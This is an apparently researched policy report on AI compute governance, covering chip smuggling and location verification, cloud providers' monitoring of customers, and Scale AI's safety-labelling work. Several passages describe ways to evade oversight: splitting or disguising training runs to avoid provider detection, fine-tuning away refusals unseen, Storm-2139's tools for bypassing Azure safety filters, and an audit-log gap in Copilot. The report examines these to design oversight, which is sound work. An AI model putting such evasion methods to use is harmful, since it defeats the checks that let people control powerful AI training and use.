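Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says Huang was wrong to claim in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It describes vendors openly selling restricted H100s in a Shenzhen market and cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in the article, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000.

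Court cases provide firmer evidence. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that in another case, US prosecutors allege smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies so the real ones could go to China unnoticed. If the allegation is true, an inspector who only compared labels with a list would have missed the swap.

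The case that has hurt NVIDIA most concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought its chips. US authorities are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with one of its executives, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. The Commerce and Justice departments say they had already demanded NVIDIA's records of its sales to Megaspeed in summer 2025.

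In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because no one can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate has to extrapolate. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, the Financial Times figure of $1 billion equals 20,000 to 33,000 chips, or 80,000 to 133,000 a year if smugglers kept up that pace. This is close to the median, but it covers a different year and depends heavily on the assumed price.

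NVIDIA told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Diverted chips may well be a small share of NVIDIA's sales, but they could still do harm. At the rate assumed above, 140,000 H100s in one cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, so their effect depends on how many end up in the same cluster.

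Researchers have also looked for traces of restricted chips in finished models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models consistent with training on those chips. If the findings are right, the companies had access to Blackwells, but the patterns alone don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented abroad.

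### How location verification works

One way to find a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (200,000 × time) ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

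A slow reply could therefore mean that the chip is in China or that the network in Malaysia is congested. A chip that is switched off or offline doesn't reply. In both cases, someone has to visit the site.

| Question | What a location check would show |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip with a known identity? | Yes, if nobody has stolen its signing key |
| Is it near its declared site? | Yes, within a radius that depends on the delay |
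| Is it in China? | Not directly, though a chip that repeatedly fails the check is suspicious |
| Who is using it? | No |
| What is it training, and has anyone tested the model? | No |

NVIDIA introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. An open-source program on the server collects data without changing anything and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls* (2026) says the system estimates location from this data and signal delays.

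On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push*. Neoclouds are smaller providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also promised to inspect customers' sites and appoint a chief compliance officer, but has not said what happens to a provider that refuses.

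The requirement could help with a provider like Megaspeed, but it does not obviously cover the shell companies and distributors that Grunewald describes. The system is also still small. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but even at $100,000 per GPU, the company's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter alone would represent sales of more than a million.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill would require some way to track the location or monitor inventories of any advanced AI chip exported from the United States, and the Commerce Department would write the rules. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's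 access to AI chips*.

The bill allows different methods. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals sent by the chips. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that they are also the cheapest. A sworn statement would do little to stop a shell company set up to disappear. The bill's effect will depend on which methods the department accepts.

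The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act, also in the package, concerns chipmaking machines and would not directly limit NVIDIA's sales.

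### NVIDIA's position and the arguments over tracking

In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement opposing backdoors, which give someone secret access to a chip, and kill switches, which let someone disable it remotely. He wrote that NVIDIA's chips have neither, and argued that they never should, because hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit such features. He accepted software that reports on a machine with its owner's knowledge and consent.

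Fleet Intelligence fits that statement in most respects, because the program is open to inspection and only reads data. Whether a foreign neocloud consents is less clear now that it must install the program. The Chip Security Act also stops short of what Reber opposed, since it provides for locating chips but not disabling them. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before going online, which would work much like a kill switch, though an openly disclosed one.

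NVIDIA has been less consistent about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory suggests at least some form of tracking is workable.

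Chip tracking would reduce honest customers' privacy. A foreign cloud provider would have to send data about its machines to an American company, and that data could reveal how much computing power the provider has and where. Checking only the chips' location could limit the intrusion, because it requires much less information than monitoring what they compute. NVIDIA invests in some cloud companies that compete with those it would monitor, so the law could also forbid it to use the data commercially.

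Huang has warned that China could win the AI race and estimated in 2025 that its AI chip market could reach $50 billion by 2026. Export controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, and Beijing has told them to avoid NVIDIA's products. Defenders of the controls reply that China was seeking independence from US chips before 2022. If so, selling China more US chips might not have slowed that effort much, but would have given Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime.

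NVIDIA now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so its larger risk is in other countries. It said in July 2026 that a proposal to restrict remote access could have "a material impact on our business". Buyers in Malaysia or Singapore may delay orders while they wait for licences, or choose a supplier that does not monitor them. Weak controls also harm NVIDIA, as in the Megaspeed case.

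NVIDIA has often opposed new limits. In 2025 it led lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US companies priority for AI chips. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks said NVIDIA had spent $5 million fighting his bill. NVIDIA now says it supports legislation on remote access and is open to limits on sales to US adversaries. This shift came just before Huang was due to testify in Congress, so NVIDIA's lobbying on the final texts will be better evidence of its position than these statements.

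### Who gets the chips, and how safely they build

Export controls restrict chip sales according to the buyer's nationality, ownership and intended use. They bar a Chinese developer from buying Blackwell chips however good its safety tests are, and they don't require a US developer to publish a safety framework before buying. The controls may still reduce some dangers by limiting the computing power a military or criminal group has to train and run models, but they do not make approved buyers test their models, secure the weights or delay a release.

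The H200 rule requires an independent laboratory, with no financial ties to anyone in the deal, to test the chips before export. This is stricter than any rule on outside testing in the safety frameworks of NVIDIA or Microsoft. But the laboratory only checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims, and no one has to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

A government could make a chip licence depend on the buyer's safety practices. Sastry and colleagues discuss proposals to license the use of large amounts of compute, along with the objections that licences could entrench the biggest companies and give regulators too much power. NVIDIA could refuse to sell to a developer without a licence, but it could not tell whether a licensed developer had run the required tests. A regulator would need evidence of that from the developer or from someone able to examine the model.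 Foster's planned bill would provide a means of enforcement after delivery, since an official who withdrew a licence could stop the chips from working. He has proposed it to prevent smuggling, not to enforce safety rules on developers.

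## Microsoft as a cloud provider that can screen, monitor and cut off customers

Microsoft keeps possession of the chips in its Azure data centres while customers use them. It can see who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, and it can shut them off, whereas NVIDIA loses most of its control over its chips once it delivers them. Cloud providers are therefore the obvious candidates to act as intermediary regulators, private firms that help a government apply rules to their own customers. US law so far requires little of them. Microsoft publishes much more about how it reviews its own AI products than about how it checks the companies that rent its machines.

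### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Governments already rely on private firms to screen and monitor customers. Banks verify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some. Heim and colleagues propose four jobs for compute providers, and a provider can do part of each without reading a customer's code or data.

| Job | What the provider can do or observe without customer data | Main limit |
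|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard the site, control access to machines, update their built-in software, run firewalls | Unlikely to stop state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Store names, payment details, internet addresses, chips rented and hours used | Customers can fake some identity details |
| Verifying claims | Check identity, recognise large training runs, estimate the operations used | Cannot confirm the training data, the model or whether a safety test took place |
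| Enforcing rules | Close an account, reduce its chips or stop a job | Cannot tell which model a customer is running on rented machines |

Microsoft secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the developer must control its own employees' access and secure the software it runs. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful developer with a careful provider is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from well-resourced experts. They want governments to consider stricter security standards for any provider able to host a frontier training run.

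Cloud providers' records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a model of unknown origin caused serious harm, investigators could use invoices and usage logs to identify which companies had rented enough chips to train it. Under the proposal, providers would usually keep detailed records confidential unless a law or warrant required disclosure, though regulators might demand immediate reports of very large training runs.

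Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer says with what the machines are doing. A developer might declare that it is training several small models, each below the size it must report to a government. The provider could check whether the chips are working together on one large job.

Confidential computing might eventually let providers verify more. A protected area of the processor would produce signed evidence that a certain program had run, without revealing the program or its data. A developer could then prove to Microsoft, or directly to a regulator, that it had run a particular safety test, though not that the test was a good one. NVIDIA's H100 already has such a protected area, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

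A provider can enforce rules without closing an account by slowing a job, reducing the number of chips the customer can use, or pausing the work during an investigation. A government could also require it to withhold a large cluster until the developer proves it has reported the planned run. Providers can enforce safety conditions without new laws by writing them into their terms of service.

### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP

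California and New York set their frontier threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer wants to reach it in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, on rented H100 chips. Assume again that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵. The developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using their shorter run and lower utilisation raises the estimate here to only about 38,000. The remaining gap implies that they assumed a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, well below the speed assumed here. On either estimate, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips.

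Microsoft could hardly overlook such a customer. Few companies ask for 29,000 accelerators joined by a fast network. Running the chips for 100 days would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The cluster would also draw about 37 megawatts almost continuously, based on 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips.

The way the machines behave can also help a provider distinguish training a model from serving it to the public. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange results in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A finished model that serves the public sends out answers continually, and its workload rises and falls with demand. Providers often already collect this kind of information to maintain their equipment and improve their service, according to six interviews Heim and colleagues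 held with cloud companies.

A provider can start estimating the number of operations from the customer's bill. If all 29,000 chips ran at their peak for the full 100 days, they would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is the most the customer could have used. Measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or electricity use can then narrow the estimate.

The upper limit is most useful for ruling customers out. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for 100 days can't exceed 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, however efficient its software is. Microsoft could therefore use invoices alone to establish that nearly all its customers fall below a rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and look more closely at the few that remain.

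### Runs that are harder to classify

A developer could try to hide a large run by dividing it between providers. If it spent 25 days with each of four companies, each would count only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But each would see 29,000 chips together performing about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the same rate as in the undivided run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate as well as the total.

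Splitting the run across several providers at the same time would also hide the rate. Ten providers supplying 2,900 chips each would see only a medium-sized job. This is technically difficult because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, and in 2024 large runs still needed all their chips in one place.

Heim and colleagues add that the next generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay under it at each one. But a developer that wanted less than a full generation's increase, such as a model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need only two. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but they compete and would have to protect their customers' secrets and avoid breaking antitrust law.

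A developer might also disguise the work, for example by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient software. This wastes expensive computing, which may deter a commercial company, but a government or criminal group with a strong reason to hide might accept the cost.

Automatic classification would make mistakes even with honest customers. Researchers trained classifiers on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 jobs that used AI chips, and the classifiers could tell ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. If a cloud provider examined 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were frontier training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time would find nine or ten of those runs but would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Commercial workloads are more varied than those in the research, so the error rate could be higher. Heim and colleagues suggest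 asking customers to declare what they are doing and having staff investigate doubtful cases before anyone contacts a regulator.

A company that trains a model in its own data centres, as Microsoft does, would have to report its own violations and may be tempted not to. Close commercial partners have a similar temptation, and Heim and colleagues give Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. They propose outside inspections, whistleblower schemes and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest that governments could license providers.

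Fine-tuning is hard to detect because it uses little compute. The earlier example of adapting Nemotron 3 Ultra with 10 billion tokens took 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in about 36 hours at the same 40% utilisation. Microsoft has no reason to single out such a job, and usage data would not show whether the customer was teaching the model accountancy or removing its refusals. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates many answers during training, and that part of the work looks like ordinary use.

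### Know-your-customer checks and US law

Microsoft has supported know-your-customer checks for cloud providers since 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed that companies hosting powerful AI should know their customers much as banks do.

Heim and colleagues would apply the strictest checks only to customers that rent enough computing for frontier work. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, tracing who ultimately owns the company and, in risky cases, commissioning an intelligence report, as banks sometimes do. Names and card details are not enough, because a determined customer can fake them, and AI tools can now produce convincing forged documents.

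The US government began to build such a system under President Joe Biden. His executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any computing cluster with a sufficiently fast network and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster in the example above peaks at 2.9 × 10¹⁹, less than a third of that. It could train a model past the 10²⁶ threshold in 100 days without its owner having to report that the cluster existed.

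The order also required cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained very large models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which US providers and their foreign resellers would verify the identity of all foreign customers, including those not working on AI. Government advisers on telecommunications objected that the rule would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would put US cloud companies at a disadvantage. Domestic developers would report their own training runs, and cloud providers did not have to verify their reports. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the customer checks to domestic developers, but only for frontier-scale computing.

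President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This did not necessarily end the proposed identity rule, which was also based on a 2021 order, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version.

The November 2026 export rule on remote access means cloud providers must now know whether a customer using many advanced chips is based in China or has a parent company there. But no federal rule appears to require Microsoft to tell the government that an American developer has rented 29,000 H100s, or to ask that developer for a safety framework. California's law puts its duties on the developer alone.

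Broader customer checks might make foreign companies fear that the US government would use the records for espionage or commercial advantage. That fear has some basis. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used a surveillance law to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules. The researchers suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Agreement on AI would probably be harder to reach than agreement on money laundering, because governments that want to attract data centres would gain by staying out.

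### What Microsoft reports about its customers

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is the company's fullest account of how it governs AI. Most of it concerns models and products Microsoft develops, or third-party AI applications it uses. It does not describe how Azure screens companies that rent large amounts of computing power.

The Sensitive Uses programme comes closest to customer screening. Staff must submit a project for review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft reviewed more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

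These reviews let Microsoft question a project before helping to build it. But a company that rents machines and writes its own software may never go through them, because it doesn't need Microsoft's help to build anything. Microsoft also doesn't report how many of the 450 projects it rejected or changed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

Microsoft gives more detail on what happens after release. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Common subjects included malicious use and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Microsoft credits outside researchers for much of this work, so the figures mainly concern flaws in its products rather than the number of dangerous cloud customers.

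A customer's audit log can be incomplete. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving an entry in the log. A regulator relying only on that log would have missed any such access. A separate system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security records for signs of abuse. It says it found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation, and it fixed the fault.

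Microsoft has also revised its internal whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. This partly addresses the worry about companies supervising their own training runs, although a complaint to an employer gives less independent protection than one to a regulator.

### Models that customers use through Azure

Microsoft can see much more when customers use a ready-made model than when they rent bare machines. If a company sends a question to an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's systems process both the question and the answer. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, so their cautious view of what a provider can observe does not apply here.

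Microsoft uses this access to monitor for abuse. Its documentation for OpenAI models on Azure describes automated filters for harmful content and a separate check for repeated patterns of misuse. Staff may review flagged material, and Microsoft can suspend a customer that does not correct the problem. Some approved customers, such as those with highly confidential data, can have human review switched off, which gives them more privacy but makes Microsoft rely more on its automated checks.

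Customers who use third-party models generally have to accept Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services, and often the model developer's terms too. Microsoft can also test a model before listing it. When Microsoft added R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025, it said it had done security reviews and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Smith later told a US Senate hearing that Microsoft had changthe model to remove harmful side effects.

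The DeepSeek case shows that Microsoft can set conditions for a model it did not build. Microsoft does not appear to have published a level of dangerous capability above which it would refuse to host such a model. Removing an open-weight model from Azure would have a limited effect, since customers could still run a downloaded copy on rented machines, where Microsoft's filters would not apply.

### Testing agreements with the US and UK

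On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), Microsoft will work with both institutions to test its frontier models and assess the safeguards. Microsoft is acting here as a developer, and the agreements do not commit it to have anyone test models that other companies train on Azure.

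Google DeepMind and xAI signed with CAISI on the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes tests before and after release. For either, developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so testers who see only the public version may learn more about its refusals than about what it can do once someone bypasses them.

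US officials had become alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The three companies' early-access agreement also carried out the Trump administration's July 2025 pledge to examine models for national security risks.

The British agreement includes research on cybersecurity and on making AI agents more reliable. Microsoft says the evaluators will give it feedback to improve its safeguards. Microsoft does not say that either institute must approve a model before release.

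### Two cases in which Microsoft acted

Microsoft has publicly used its powers as a supplier at least twice, once after it found abuse itself and once after journalists reported abuse.

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image-generation models on Azure. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had built tools to get around the safety filters and sold access to others. Users made harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the access it knew about, strengthened its safeguards and sued in federal court in Virginia. It made the case public in January 2025 and obtained an order to seize a website the group relied on. In February it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

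Microsoft was responding to misuse of a hosted service, where it could see much of what users were doing. Identity checks alone would not have stopped the group, because the credentials belonged to real customers who had presumably passed those checks. Microsoft needed to notice that those accounts were being used differently.

The other case involved a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure as part of a mass surveillance programme. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence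 supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Smith also said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. This approach is close to what Heim and colleagues propose, and it shows that a provider can sometimes confirm a serious violation without reading customer data.

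The case is less encouraging as an example of detection. Microsoft had the business records before the Guardian published, yet a review it announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The company acted only after journalists told it what to look for. A cloud provider can hold the relevant records for years without anyone examining them together, particularly when the customer is large and valuable.

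The effect of the withdrawal was also limited. Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If that account is right, the programme may have continued without Microsoft. A developer that lost access to Azure during a training run would face more disruption, because it would need to find tens of thousands of connected chips, but a competitor might be willing to supply them.

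The two cases show that Microsoft can investigate and withdraw services when its terms are clear and the evidence is strong. Neither case involved training a frontier model, and Microsoft does not appear to have publicly stopped a customer's training run because the model was too dangerous. For a training run, it has less evidence and no published rule for when to act.

### Microsoft's say over OpenAI's releases

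Microsoft once had a more direct role in the release of OpenAI's models. The companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed the most capable models before either company released them. Microsoft was a cloud supplier that also wanted to put the models into its own products, so it had reasons both to find dangers and to release quickly.

Microsoft bypassed this check at least once. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that small tests took place before the board had reviewed the model.

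Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board. It took an observer seat after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024.

The agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 mostly concerns commercial rights. It lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The companies said that "appropriate safety guardrails" would apply to models developed after that point, but did not explain what these were. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and contract terms depend on its decision. The announcement did not give the panel or Microsoft the power to stop an unsafe release.

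OpenAI gave that power to its own Safety and Security Committee. In commitments it made to the attorney general of Delaware as part of its reorganisation the same month, OpenAI said the committee could require safeguards or halt a release. The full contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft are not public, so they could contain a safety clause that neither company has described. The 2026 transparency report does not mention the joint board, and it is unclear whether the board still meets.

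Microsoft certainly still controls its own services. It can refuse to offer a new OpenAI model on Azure, leave it out of Copilot or delay it for more tests. These steps can protect Microsoft's own customers from a model it considers unsafe, but they can no longer keep that model off the market, because OpenAI can now sell through any cloud. A refusal would also put at risk some of the $10 billion Microsoft earns from OpenAI in a quarter.

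## Scale AI as a supplier of training data and safety tests

Scale AI supplies examples and rankings that teach other companies' models which requests to refuse, and it builds safety tests that measure how well the models do this. These roles can conflict because Scale AI has sold data to developers whose models it ranks. Meta also owns almost half of the company.

### How ranked answers teach a model to refuse

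Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which workers compare the model's answers and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user asks what to put in a neighbour's dog's food to keep the dog quiet at night. The model writes two answers:

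- Answer A declines to suggest a drug, warns that sedatives can kill a dog and recommends talking to the neighbour.
- Answer B names a sedative and gives a dose for the dog's weight.

A worker ranks A above B. The reward model gives the answers scores a and b, and a standard formula turns the difference into the probability that a worker prefers A:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

If the reward model's initial scores are a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, A has only a 43% chance of winning. Training on this ranking and many similar ones might move the scores to a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, which raises the chance to 88%. The main model then learns to write more answers like A, although nobody has given it a rule about dogs or sedatives.

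The model can also learn to refuse harmless requests. If workers prefer a refusal whenever a request mentions a sedative, the model may refuse to tell a pet owner what vets use before surgery. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025), a study by Scale AI researchers, calls this over-refusal and gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a thread, which is part of a running program. To prevent over-refusal, the developer also needs examples in which workers prefer the helpful answer.

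Human rankings are only one of several safeguards. Knight and colleagues note that developers also get feedback from AI models, filter requests and answers, and monitor users for patterns of misuse. Scale AI's data can make a model refuse more or fewer requests, but it does not alone determine how safe the finished product is.

### Who sets the values

The developer usually has the most say, because it writes or approves the instructions that workers follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The same worker might reasonably have chosen answer B about the dog under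 the first instruction and answer A under the second.

Instructions to contractors never settle every case. The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and on the rest, the ranking depended on who got the task. Workers' own values influence these rankings, although a reward model learns from many people, which dilutes any one person's view.

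The labelling firm chooses and trains the workers, and decides which answers count as mistakes. Scale Labs' *MASK* describes how Scale AI did this for its own test of whether models lie. Employees wrote training materials and a quiz that every worker had to pass. They reviewed each worker's first three tasks, sent back the poor ones with comments and promoted some workers to reviewers. Separate auditors then checked a random 10% of the finished tasks to make sure the error rate was below 5%. Scale AI kept about 65% of the examples. On a customer's project, similar checks would give Scale AI some influence wherever the developer's instructions were unclear.

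OpenAI and Anthropic publish general principles for how their models should behave, but developers rarely publish the detailed instructions they send to labelling firms. If a model refuses a harmless question about sedatives, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer intended the refusal or Scale AI's reviewers read the instructions too strictly.

### Pay and disturbing material

Scale AI recruits many of its workers through online platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks, and generally treats them as independent contractors. Their working conditions matter for safety as well as fairness, because a worker who loses pay when a task runs long has a reason to rush the borderline cases, which need the most thought.

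Workers have sued Scale AI over pay and working conditions. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleges that Scale AI should have treated its workers as employees. He says it recruited them with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when they exceeded a time limit. In May 2025 another former worker, Chloe Agape, alleged that the company's tracking software ignored time spent in meetings and on calls, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Six contractors sued in January 2025, claiming that material they handled on Outlier caused them severe psychological harm, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*.

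Scale AI disputes the claims. A spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that feedback from workers was "overwhelmingly positive", that the company works hard to pay them fairly and that it would defend itself against inaccurate claims.

McKinney's case ended in a settlement. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* says the court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund for people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale AI denied liability. Agape worked from New York City, so the fund probably does not cover her claim. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations of psychological harm are true.

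The settlement does not prove that Scale AI broke the law, but California's employment rules gave the company a reason to avoid a trial. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. The second point would be hard to prove for a company whose main business includes labelling data. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, makes this argument, which is sound despite the firm's interest in it.

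The US Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale AI under the federal minimum wage and overtime law since at least August 2024. Babu (2025) reports in *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* that the department closed the inquiry in May 2025 and that Scale AI said it was "pleased with the update". Eight days earlier, the department had told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that made it harder for companies to use contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Labor Department Pauses Gig Worker Rule, Plans Repeal* (2025). This policy change may have contributed to the decision, and the closure does not establish that Scale AI obeyed the law.

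Evidence from outside the courts points to wider problems in the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The contractors describe pay cuts for tasks that run over time, much as McKinney does. The interviews cover several companies and include only people willing to talk, so they can't show how common the problem is at Scale AI.

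Some exposure to disturbing material is hard to avoid. As National Law Review explains, people often have to label harmful content repeatedly before a model can recognise it. An employer can still limit how much each worker sees, warn workers in advance, let them decline a task without penalty and pay for counselling.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, published sourcing guidelines for this kind of work in 2022. They call for pay above the local living wage, a pilot before the main project, suitable workers, verified instructions and regular communication. A pilot is directly relevant to McKinney's complaint because it lets a company measure how long a task takes before setting a time limit. Scale AI's quiz, trial tasks and feedback for MASK fit the guidance on instructions and communication, but its account omits what it paid.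 The guidelines also address the companies that order the work, so a developer that demands a low price or a short deadline shares responsibility for the results.

### The exposed project files

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The publication's reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Others listed workers' names and private email addresses, with notes on whether Scale AI suspected them of cheating.

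Scale AI replied that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. It does not appear to have published the results. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the files, and Business Insider did not report a break-in.

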